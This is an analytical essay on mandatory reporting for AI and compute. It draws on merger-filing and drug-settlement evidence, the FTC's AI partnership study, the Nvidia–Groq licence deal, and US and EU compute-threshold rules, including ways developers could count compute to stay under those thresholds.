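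On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the OpenAI Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans a new AI safety regulator and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. Companies may have to notify the regulator of incidents rapidly, let outsiders evaluate their models and keep security controls in place throughout development. The last two duties would apply before a company knows that anything is wrong. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether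 to notify anyone.

Two of the recommendations are in tension. One asks the government to consider legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses. Another suggests making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to prevent harm by a model it developed. A company that fears prosecution will be slower to report, so how much the regulator learns may depend on how far the protection extends.

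### Plans change, reports are vague and review takes time

An early report goes out of date when plans change. This is a strong objection to one-off reports about internal models, for the reasons Kwon and Casper give, but a much weaker one for contracts, where the price, quantity and delivery date hold until the parties renegotiate. A rule could require an update when one of these figures changes by more than, say, a quarter. The sensible time to report a training run is shortly before it starts, even if the company reserved the chips a year earlier. Reporting the contract and the run separately would cost more than filing one report, but each report would describe something the company had already decided.

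Companies may also respond to an early deadline with a vague description, such as "capacity for general AI development". Regulators can limit this by asking for numbers and names, or for the draft contract itself. Even a vague report has some value, because the regulator learns from it that a deal exists and who is behind it. Zambrano notes that American agencies can open an investigation based on a newspaper article. A vague report is at least as good a lead, and it arrives before the signing. But staff can't judge the deal from the report alone, so a regulator without the power to ask follow-up questions would gain little from it.

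The objection about delay is harder to answer. Chips and gas turbines are scarce, and a buyer that has to wait a month may lose its place in line to one that doesn't. A duty to report need not include a duty to wait, but a company could then sign an hour after filing, too soon for the regulator to use the information. Some gap between filing and signing is therefore necessary, and it would delay harmless deals too. If the paperwork in the basic example cost 1 and the wait cost 3, the total of 4 would still be below the limit of 5.2. If harmful deals were ten times rarer, the total would be nearly eight times the limit.

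Another approach is to delay the commitment instead of requiring an earlier report. The parties could sign at once, on condition that either can cancel without penalty for the first 60 days, and file the contract on the day of signing. The buyer keeps its place in the queue, and the regulator still sees the terms while they are easy to change. The disadvantage is that the supplier cannot count on the order for two months, and a supplier with a long waiting list might prefer a customer the rule does not cover.

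A company that doesn't file a short report early sometimes has to produce far more material later. In a labour dispute that Zambrano describes, McDonald's objected to federal subpoenas seeking 160,000 pages, which it said would cost more than $1 million to answer, when it could not have been liable for more than $50,000. The court enforced them anyway. An early filing would not always prevent such a demand, since a regulator that finds something worrying in it will want the documents too.

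## Private deals that had to be filed, and deals that escaped filing

US companies have had to report large mergers in advance for almost half a century, and drug companies have had to file certain settlements with regulators since 2004. Neither rule covers every deal, so economists can compare deals that regulators saw with deals they did not. There is less evidence on AI deals. The FTC has studied three partnerships, and the Justice Department is investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq.

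### How merger filing works

Before 1976 the antitrust agencies had no list of planned mergers. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* quotes Senator Philip Hart, who sponsored the law that changed this, warning that the agencies might also miss any merger the *Wall Street Journal* missed. Some companies took advantage with "midnight mergers", closing a deal quickly and quietly, then fighting in court while they combined their operations. When El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times, according to *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market.

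Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, both companies in a reportable merger send a form to the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait 10 to 30 days before closing (Wollmann, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*). During the wait, agency staff decide whether to make a "second request", which demands many more documents and extends the wait. If the agencies don't object, the deal can close. The Act doesn't change which mergers are legal, so the agencies can also sue over a harmful merger that nobody had to report, if they find out about it.

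Staff reviewed over 3,000 filings in the year or so after February 2025, according to the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). Companies were then using a longer form, which a federal court has since struck down. The FTC also complains that companies sometimes change a deal late in the review, leaving staff with documents about the old version and no way to extend the waiting period while they study the new one.

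Most mergers are too small to require a filing, because Congress assumed that only very large ones could do much harm. The exemption is wider for companies whose value lies in patents, trade secrets and other things that do not appear on their balance sheets. In 2022 the ordinary threshold was $101 million, but Wollmann notes that a buyer could pay up to about $404 million for such a company without filing. Many young AI companies are like this, since they rent their computers and own little besides code. So a buyer can acquire some AI start-ups outright without filing.

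### What companies did when the threshold rose

In 2001 Congress raised the threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million, and the number of notifications fell by 70 percent. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compares mergers worth more than $50 million, which companies had to report both before and after the change, with the smaller ones that became exempt. A recession or a new president would affect both groups, so a change in only one of them probably came from the new rule. The paper also separates mergers between companies in the same industry from other mergers, because an antitrust agency has more reason to block a merger of competitors.

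Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group, and he attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to lighter scrutiny. There was no such rise among the large mergers that still had to be filed. This is good evidence that filing deters some mergers, an effect that the model of early filing in the last section left out.

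Wollmann's study is much weaker evidence that the extra mergers did harm, as Truth on the Market pointed out when the study appeared. Some companies may have been avoiding good mergers because filing was expensive or because they feared a mistaken challenge. Wollmann wrote that his findings did not favour one threshold over another. The data also don't show whether fewer bad mergers were blocked. The agencies blocked about 13 mergers a year before the change and about 9 a year after it, out of more than 3,000 a year, and such small numbers could differ by chance.

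Truth on the Market also objected to how the study identifies competitors. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code, but these codes are broad. Among 80 criminal price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, 52 concerned markets no more than a hundredth the size of the industry the code described. Many of the merging "competitors" may therefore never have competed. But misclassification would normally blur the difference between mergers of competitors and other mergers, and it is hard to see why it would create a difference that appeared only in 2001 and only among newly exempt deals. The objection is a stronger reason to avoid estimating the harm from these figures than to doubt the difference itself.

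The higher threshold also made companies more secretive. Wollmann studied over 123,000 mergers between 1994 and 2011 and found that about 60 percent had no published price. After 2001, mergers with unpublished prices rose by nearly 50 percent relative to the rest. This makes sense if companies keep prices secret deliberately, because a company with an exempt deal might attract an investigation by publicizing it, while a company that has already told the regulator loses nothing by telling the newspapers. Law firms advise clients about this risk.

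Some of the missing prices can be worked out from company accounts, because listed companies must report what they spend on acquisitions each year. If a company spent $60 million on two acquisitions and published a price of $25 million for one, it must have paid $35 million for the other. Most of the prices recovered this way were between $10 million and $100 million, so the original law would have covered most of these deals, but the amended law did not. For years the agencies apparently drew no conclusions from these companies' silence, which suggests that regulators can't count on silence to alert them to such deals.

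### Dialysis clinics

Wollmann's later study of dialysis, which cleans the blood of people with kidney failure, addresses the question of harm directly. Patients need several sessions a week and go to a nearby clinic, so two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each can make up an entire local market. Medicare sets most of the prices, so a clinic attracts patients by treating them well, and it has less reason to do so if it buys its only rival.

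Wollmann collected about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report around half of them. He predicted how each change would affect local concentration with a standard formula, which multiplies the buyer's market share in percent by the seller's and doubles the result. If a town has three clinics of equal size and two merge, the formula gives 2 × 33.3 × 33.3, or about 2,200. If it has two clinics of equal size and they merge, the formula gives 2 × 50 × 50, or 5,000.

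Among reported purchases, the share in which the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic rose steeply with this number and approached 90 percent in the worst cases. Among exempt purchases, the share stayed close to zero, even when the buyer gained a monopoly. Wollmann estimates that exemption makes enforcement about 90 percent less likely, all else equal.

After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and their hospitalisation rates rose by 4 points from 64 percent. Both rates had been stable beforehand. Truth on the Market's complaint about industry codes does not apply here, because Wollmann measured markets by where patients were treated.

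He then modeled how patients choose clinics, how clinics choose quality and how the FTC responds, and used the model to estimate what would have happened if companies had had to report every purchase. The estimated benefit was about $2.1 billion, mostly from fewer patient deaths, while the extra work for the FTC would have cost $10 million. Spread over roughly 2,000 exempt purchases, that is about $1 million of benefit and $5,000 of cost per clinic. The $10 million excludes the companies' own filing costs, but those would have to reach about $1 million per clinic to cancel the benefit, which is implausible for a short form.

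The simulation assumes that the FTC would have policed small purchases as effectively as large ones. The FTC would have had about twice as many purchases to review, although companies would presumably have stopped proposing the worst of them. The result also covers only one industry, which Wollmann picked partly because he could measure quality there.

In the last section's model, dialysis has a high share of harmful deals and a very low chance that the regulator finds them later, both of which favour early filing. The FTC prevented about 300 ownership changes, presumably nearly all among the roughly 2,000 that companies had to report. That is about 15 percent, compared with 5 percent in the invented example. Outsiders may find AI contracts as rarely as they find dialysis deals, but it is unknown whether as many of them are harmful, and there is no equivalent of Medicare's patient records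 to show it.

### Drug-patent settlements

Drug companies file a narrower kind of contract after signing it. The maker of a brand-name drug often sues a company that plans to sell a cheaper generic copy, claiming that the copy infringes its patent. Many of these cases settle, and in some settlements the brand-name company pays the generic company, which agrees to stay off the market until a later date. Critics call this pay-for-delay.

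Such a payment can suit both sides. Suppose the brand-name company earns $100 million a year alone, but would earn $30 million if the generic arrived, while the generic maker would earn $20 million. Customers would save a good deal of money from that competition. If the brand-name company instead pays its rival $25 million a year to wait, it keeps $75 million. Both companies then earn more than they would by competing, so neither has any reason to complain to a regulator.

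A 2003 Medicare law requires the companies to file these settlements with the FTC and the Justice Department within ten business days of signing, but they don't have to wait for a response. FTC staff count how many settlements both restrict the generic's entry and appear to compensate the generic company.

| Fiscal year | Final settlements filed | Suspected pay-for-delay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
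| 2011 | 156 | 28 | 18% |
| 2012 | 140 | 40 | 29% |
| 2013 | 145 | 29 | 20% |
| 2016 | 232 | 1 | 0.4% |

The filing duty applied in every year of the table, so it can't explain the fall after 2013. Several appeals courts had held that a payment was generally lawful as long as it did not keep the generic out longer than the patent would have. In June 2013 the Supreme Court rejected that test in *FTC v. Actavis* and told judges to weigh each settlement's effect on competition, and to be especially suspicious of large unexplained payments.

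Filing alone also did little to deter pay-for-delay deals in the years before the ruling. FTC staff found no suspected pay-for-delay among the settlements filed in fiscal 2004, the first year of the filing requirement. Two appeals court decisions favored the companies in 2005, and by fiscal 2006 half of the settlements filed were suspect. Companies were sending the FTC contracts they knew it disliked because they expected to win if it sued.

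Filing probably made the ruling more effective, though. After *Actavis*, a company that paid a rival to wait could expect the FTC to read the contract within weeks. We can't measure how much this added, because companies had to file both before and after the ruling, so there is no group without filing to compare them with. The filings had also helped build the case against these payments. In 2010, FTC staff used them to estimate that settlements with a payment kept generics off the market almost 17 months longer, on average, than settlements without one, and that this cost buyers about $3.5 billion a year.

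A settlement counted as suspect may still be lawful. The 2016 figure leaves out settlements in which the brand-name company paid only modest legal costs, so the real fall was probably smaller than the table shows. Companies may also have compensated each other in ways that staff did not recognise, such as a side deal on another drug at a generous price.

Under this design, AI contracts would be filed just after signing. A few years of filings would show how many contain a clause that a regulator should worry about, and so how common harmful deals are, which the last section's model could not show. Filing after signing would not delay any chip deliveries, but the regulator would see each contract too late to change it.

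### The FTC's orders to five AI companies

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The companies supplied answers through September, and FTC staff published their report in January 2025. This was fairly quick compared with the FTC's study of acquisitions by the five largest US technology companies. The FTC ordered those companies to list a decade of acquisitions in February 2020, and Wollmann notes that its report took 18 months.

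Newspapers had already reported the size of the investments. The non-public documents added the terms, and showed that a large part of the money would return to the investor as spending on its own cloud. Some exclusivity terms limited where a developer could buy computing power or offer its models. The investors had also obtained rights to be consulted about certain decisions, or some control over them, without buying the company. These rights were the most useful discovery for regulators, who can tell little from a minority stake about who can influence a developer's decisions.

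To protect the companies' secrets, FTC staff often described a term in their report without naming the partnership it came from. An outside researcher can learn that a clause exists but may not be able to tell whose it is, although the FTC knows.

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, agreed that the FTC should publish what it had learned about the partnerships, but dissented from the staff's discussion of possible effects on competition, such as other developers losing access to chips and engineers or finding it costly to switch clouds. Ferguson considered this discussion speculative. He warned against rushing to regulate AI, but also wanted the government to watch for large companies that use their position to stifle new rivals. The commissioners had the same contracts and still disagreed about their likely effects. Documents from three deals that are a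 year or two old can't settle that disagreement, and an earlier filing would have left even more room for it.

Information collected through a one-time order also goes out of date. In November 2024, after the FTC had received the answers, Amazon announced that it would invest another $4 billion in Anthropic. On 21 January 2025, four days after the FTC published its report, Microsoft announced that it was no longer OpenAI's exclusive supplier of new computing capacity but had kept a right of first refusal.

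### Nvidia and Groq

Ferguson became chairman of the FTC in January 2025. A year later, three weeks after the largest licence-and-hire deal, he said that the agency would look into such deals. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic senators, noted his statement in a letter urging the agency to do so.

On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that Nvidia would take a nonexclusive license to its technology and hire several of its staff, including its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross. Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a model after training. Neither company's announcement established the price. Alex Davis, whose firm had invested in Groq, put the price at $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). Reuters later used $17 billion, as CNA's *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup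 Groq, NYT reports* shows. Both figures are more than 100 times the filing threshold.

Nvidia's deal with Groq escaped filing because the law covers purchases of shares and assets, while Nvidia paid for a nonexclusive licence and hired Groq's engineers. Hiring someone is not a purchase of an asset. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Substance Over Form* (2026) explains that, under a long-standing informal FTC interpretation, an exclusive licence is an asset but a nonexclusive one is not. The reasoning is that a company that grants a nonexclusive licence can still use the technology and license it to others, so competition survives. This is sensible for an ordinary software licence, but much less convincing when the engineers who would have improved the technology leave with the licence, as Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argued in a letter to Nvidia. They also cited a report that OpenAI had been discussing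 Groq's chips as an alternative to Nvidia's and that the talks ended after the deal.

Under the FTC's merger rule *§ 801.90* (2010), the agencies ignore any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to file, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. In one of the rule's examples, the owner of a chain of twenty hardware stores agrees to sell it for more than $50 million, then splits the sale into five contracts of $12 million that close on five successive days. Each contract is below the filing threshold, but the agencies would treat the five as a single sale.

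The FTC used the rule this year against Edwards Lifesciences, a medical device company. Edwards bought the start-up JC Medical in July 2024 for $115 million plus later payments, when the filing threshold was $119.5 million. It also invested $25 million in the seller. The FTC (2026) alleged that the investment was part of the price, which would bring the total to at least $140 million. One day after the purchase, Edwards tried to buy JC Medical's only US competitor in clinical trials. Edwards and the seller agreed to pay $12 million, the largest penalty ever for failing to file, but denied breaking the law.

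The Groq deal passes the filing threshold without anyone adding up payments, but the case is harder for the government because the dispute is about whether Nvidia acquired anything that counts. The FTC set out its test after Canon bought a medical business from Toshiba. Toshiba sold the voting shares to a specially created company for $900, and sold Canon one non-voting share and some options for about $6 billion. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle. The FTC asks whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba wanted its money fast to stay out of bankruptcy. The FTC accepted that this motive might be legitimate but said the structure still counted as avoidance, because the speed came from skipping the waiting period.

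By this test, Nvidia's best explanation for the Groq deal would probably be that it wanted the chip designs and the engineers but not Groq's cloud business, which would be a reason not to buy the company even if there were no review. Wanting to move before competitors did would be a weaker explanation, because the time saved came from skipping the review. Groq still runs the cloud business, and in August 2026 it said it was raising $350 million, with Nvidia planning to take part. This fits the explanation that Nvidia didn't want the cloud business reasonably well, although a start-up that depends on Nvidia for technology and money is a weak rival.

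Under the FTC's own guidance, companies that intended to avoid a review have also not broken the rule unless the substance of their deal was reportable. A buyer can lawfully stop just below the threshold if it pays nothing on the side. If Nvidia received only a nonexclusive licence and some new employees, the deal's form matches its substance and the informal interpretation protects it. The Justice Department would have to show that the licence was exclusive in practice or that other assets changed hands. The senators rely on a press report that Nvidia would get "all of Groq's assets", which Groq's announcement contradicted.

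Nvidia's public defence is broader. A spokesman called the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs, and said the law protects the right of inventors and workers "to pursue their dreams", according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*. This defence has some merit, since workers can change jobs without government permission, and a rule that made hiring reportable could make start-up staff less attractive to hire. But it is a stronger argument against blocking such a deal than against requiring companies to report one.

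The Justice Department opened its investigation shortly after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The agency could fine the company, but The Indian Express reported that it would probably not require the companies to undo the deal. The maximum fine is $53,088 a day, according to Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR* (2026). From the announcement to early December 2026, that comes to about $18 million, or roughly 0.1 percent of the deal's price, which a company in a hurry might be willing to pay.

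The regulator knew about the deal because Groq announced it publicly the day it was made. But there was no waiting period to stop Nvidia from using what it had bought. On 16 March 2026, twelve weeks after the announcement, Nvidia presented a new inference processor that used Groq's technology. The investigation was still open in September.

Nvidia's agreed purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is a conventional acquisition for $12.93 billion that Nvidia expects to close in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the Justice Department is already asking how Nvidia might use the platform to harm rivals. With Groq, the department instead has to ask about past conduct, including whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce AI chips if they also bought networking equipment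 and Groq processors.

In November the news site Semafor reported a Justice Department antitrust investigation of Nvidia but did not say what the investigation covers, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. By early December the department had not announced any outcome on Groq.

The agencies are considering whether to close the gap. In March 2026 the FTC described an "uptick" in unreported deals that in practice eliminate a competitor, including licences combined with hiring, and asked for comments on changing the rules. Davis Polk (2026) warned that these deals would be difficult to define and that a careless definition could cover many ordinary licences. A rule could avoid much of this problem by covering only licences above the usual threshold whose buyer also hires, say, at least a quarter of the seller's engineers within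 a year. Companies would no doubt then hire just under a quarter to avoid filing. The FTC had promised to propose a rule by the end of 2026, and according to National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* it was still reviewing comments in November.

### What a safety regulator could learn from these filings

An AI safety office with access to every merger filing would know who was about to take control of a developer, a chip designer or a platform for distributing models. A developer's safety practices may change under a new owner, so the office could ask the buyer whether it planned to keep the staff who test for dangerous capabilities. If licence-and-hire deals became reportable, the office would also learn when a team with unusual expertise was moving to another company.

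A regulator relying on merger filings would learn almost nothing about computing power. The merger rules exempt goods that a company buys in the ordinary course of business, explicitly including new goods and electricity, unless the buyer acquires them as part of a whole operating business. Anthropic could therefore buy billions of dollars' worth of new chips, and the generators to run them, without a merger filing. A developer that trains a far more capable model on computers it already has makes no deal, so it has nothing to file.

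The terms that FTC staff found in the partnership contracts are closer to what a safety office needs. An exclusive cloud agreement shows where a developer's models run, so the office knows which provider to question. A spending commitment gives a rough upper range for computing, although the money also pays for storage and customer traffic. Consultation rights might show that an investor has some say over a developer's releases. But the FTC asked about competition, so the answers to its questions are unlikely to describe what a model can do or how the developer tested it.

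The success of merger and drug filings also depended on laws that defined a bad deal. FTC staff can judge a clinic purchase against a legal standard on competition and go to court. When the standard for drug settlements was weak, companies kept filing suspect contracts for years, until the Supreme Court changed the law. A safety office that learned of an alarming chip purchase would usually have no equivalent standard to apply. It could still ask questions, warn other agencies or prepare to inspect, and those may be good enough reasons to want the report. But the dialysis study's ratio of benefits to costs should not be applied to an office that has no such standard to enforce.

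The antitrust agencies also could not simply forward the merger filings they hold, because those filings are confidential. In its request for comments, the FTC asks about using voluntary waivers so that it could discuss filings with the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department. A defence law passed in 2023 requires some companies to send that department a copy of their merger filing. Congress could require the same for an AI safety office. This would cost companies very little, because the document already exists, but the office would learn only of deals that companies must report under antitrust law.

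## Reporting the computing power used for AI

Merger filings contain almost nothing about computing power, so governments have had to write separate rules to learn about large AI computations. Most of these rules set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a company takes on legal duties. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a chip. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The usual US threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which several state laws use to define large developers.

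### Why governments count compute

A developer can calculate how much compute training will take before the model exists, when nobody can yet measure how dangerous it will be. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives other reasons for basing rules on compute. Every developer needs it, and training with more of it generally produces better models. Outsiders can check afterwards how much a developer used. Frontier training is also so expensive that a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

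Suppose a developer reserves 100,000 chips for a 90-day run. Each chip can do at most 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer expects 40 percent of that. Together the chips do 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. The run passes 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^26 in about 29 days, and reaches about 3 × 10^26 by day 90.

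The developer knows the number of chips and the length of the booking before the run starts, and has to estimate only the 40 percent figure. The run would finish below 10^26 only if that figure turned out to be lower than 13 percent. A report of planned compute is therefore much closer to Grossman's countable apples than to a claim that a model is safe.

Training compute is a poor guide to some dangers, though. The law journal article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers set to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, and models of this kind can take very little compute to train. The article therefore recommends using a compute threshold to choose which models to examine more closely.

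### The US reporting rule and its end

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, broad AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public health, and from anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started on 26 January 2024 with a compulsory survey of companies it had already identified, so a developer unknown to BIS would not have received one.

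In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to report without being asked. The proposal, published in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2024), covered any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second and machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. The cluster in the example above has a theoretical maximum of exactly 10^20 operations per second, so one more chip would have made it reportable.

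Companies would have emailed BIS four times a year to list the runs and clusters they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the training plans, the protection of the model's weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Companies would have had 30 days to answer.

BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds at the time, since developers had used less than 10^26 operations for almost every existing model. It estimated that the paperwork would take all of them together 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared this equally, each would spend about 330 hours a year, which is little for a company that can afford such a large training run.

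The rule would have required disclosure before commitment for most training runs, because few developers start a run of this size on less than three months' notice. But a developer that settled on a run on 20 April and started it on 1 May would not have had to report it until its next notice was due on 15 July. By then the run in the example would have used about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule would have been less useful for contracts, because a developer that reserves capacity as early as Anthropic does would have signed for its chips long before the six-month window opened.

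BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The rule would not have let BIS stop a training run. Its stated purpose was to find out whether the defence industry would have safe and reliable models to use.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025. He then ordered agencies to review everything they had done under it, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The BIS rule was still a proposal, so no company ever had to send a quarterly notice. However, the Defense Production Act is still law, and BIS carried out its 2024 survey before it proposed the rule. A later administration could therefore survey the known developers again fairly quickly.

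### The EU's two-week notice

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The company behind the model must then test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The company can argue in the same notice that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model that nobody reported, according to the legal text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*. It must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

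A developer that books 100,000 chips for 90 days knows immediately that its training run will pass 10^25 FLOP. If it books them a month ahead, the two-week deadline for notice passes before training begins, so the notice is pre-commitment disclosure of the run. If it settles its plans on the day training starts, the run in the example will have used 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the deadline, nearly five times the threshold.

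A larger gap concerns models that never go on sale. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer that trained a powerful model only for its own staff could argue that it had nothing to report. The Commission might disagree, but it would first have to learn that the model existed, which is the problem Kwon and Casper describe. The abandoned US rule handled this case better because the training run triggered the reporting requirement, whatever the company did with the model afterwards.

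The Commission does not appear to have published how many notices it has received. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports second-hand an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that more than 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP in May 2026. The number of notices could legitimately be lower, since some of those models may not be on the EU market and older ones have extra time to comply.

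Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime its AI Office, the unit that supervises these models, held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The Commission still prefers to try these dialogues first. If they fail, it can demand information or access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, or have a model withdrawn.

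The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety and security, including how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the dialogues. As Mondaq describes them, neither set covered how much compute anyone had used.

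The Commission took a harder tone in September after a string of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. A Commission spokesman said it could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies to its requests for information, which do not in themselves establish any breach, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

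The first months of enforcement therefore show that the AI Office is willing to ask questions. They show little about how well the notification duty works, because the public can see neither the notices nor any case against a company that failed to send one.

### How a developer can stay under the line

The usefulness of a compute threshold depends on how developers count compute, and they have a lot of freedom in what to include. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that a developer should count nearly everything it spends on making the model, except work that only reduces risks to society.

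In a hypothetical example, a model's final pre-training run used 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer used another 2.5 × 10^25 on fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets a score for its answers. Another model used 3 × 10^25 to write synthetic training data. The developer also used 2 × 10^25 on versions it abandoned and 0.5 × 10^25 on safety tests. The table shows the model's total under four ways of counting.

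| Counting method | What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | Final pre-training run | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| All training of the final model | The above, plus fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| The EU's method | The above, plus synthetic data | 1.25 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues' method | The above, plus abandoned versions | 1.45 × 10^26 | Yes |

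The EU's actual threshold is ten times lower, so this model would exceed it by any method, but the same differences matter for a smaller model near 10^25. The US proposal is closest to the second row. BIS included fine-tuning in its definition of training but did not make clear whether a company had to add the fine-tuning to the pre-training run or count each as a separate run.

The most contested question is whether to count abandoned versions of a model. Developers often train several versions and keep the best one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out the discarded ones. Casper and colleagues consider this a loophole, since a developer could move much of its spending into exempt experiments and still use what it learned from them. They are probably right about large abandoned runs, but they concede that it is unclear whether to count basic research, because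 a company may use one experiment in many models.

Fine-tuning is harder to deal with because it can improve a model a lot with little compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, many techniques applied after pre-training improve a model as much as five times more training compute would, and a few as much as 20 times more. With a fivefold technique, the hypothetical model would perform like one trained on 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP but still fall below the threshold under the second method. Counting the extra operations hardly helps if there are few of them. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, included a separate, lower threshold for fine-tuning. Using more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model.

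Synthetic data lets a developer attribute some of the compute behind one model to another. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Casper and colleagues give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, a figure that left out the cost of the teacher. A regulator that counted the same way would record a low figure for the student and might not learn about the teacher, especially if the teacher never went on sale. If the developer buys the outputs from another company, it may not know how much compute went into them. Casper and colleagues would allow a reasonable estimate, and they suggest a separate cost threshold because the developer knows what it paid.

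Training thresholds do not count the compute a company uses to run a finished model. A developer can often get equally good results by training a somewhat smaller model and giving it more computing time for each answer. The developer can also run a very large number of copies at once. The Medicare breach came from running a model rather than training one. The cluster trigger in the US proposal would have covered some of this use, since companies would have had to report a large cluster whether they used it for training or for running models.

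The last method is to split the work. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the spring, add 6 × 10^25 in the autumn and call the result a new model. The European Commission in principle prevents this by treating the stages of a model's development as parts of one model. Two companies could also each do half the training, so Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as a single developer. Or a company could release a half-trained model to the public and then continue training it, claiming the exemption that Casper and colleagues would give to free, open models. They therefore suggest counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months.

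A developer could also avoid reporting by dividing a cluster. Two buildings with 60,000 of the example's chips each would together have had a capacity well over 10^20 operations per second. But under the US proposal, if the link between them ran at less than 300 gigabits per second, each building would have counted separately and neither would have been reportable. A slow link makes it harder to train one model across both buildings, but it matters much less if the developer only wants to run models.

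A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. These improvements are equivalent to doubling compute roughly every nine months, according to research cited in the law journal article. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 in two and a half years. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and BIS planned to update its own. Casper and colleagues want regulators to revisit thresholds as often as every quarter, though changes that frequent would make it harder for developers to plan training runs a year ahead.

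They also recommend an itemised report, in which the developer lists each activity, how it estimated the compute and why it left anything out. This is probably more useful than a perfect definition, because a regulator can add up the items in whichever way suits its purpose. A developer could still omit an item, so the regulator needs someone else's records to check the list against.

### Checking a report

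A regulator could check a developer's reported compute against its cloud bill. In the worked example, the provider would have charged for 100,000 chips over 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. At full speed those chips could have done 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the regulator would know the run was no larger than that. If the developer claimed to have used only 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have to explain why it used less than 12 percent of the capacity it paid for.

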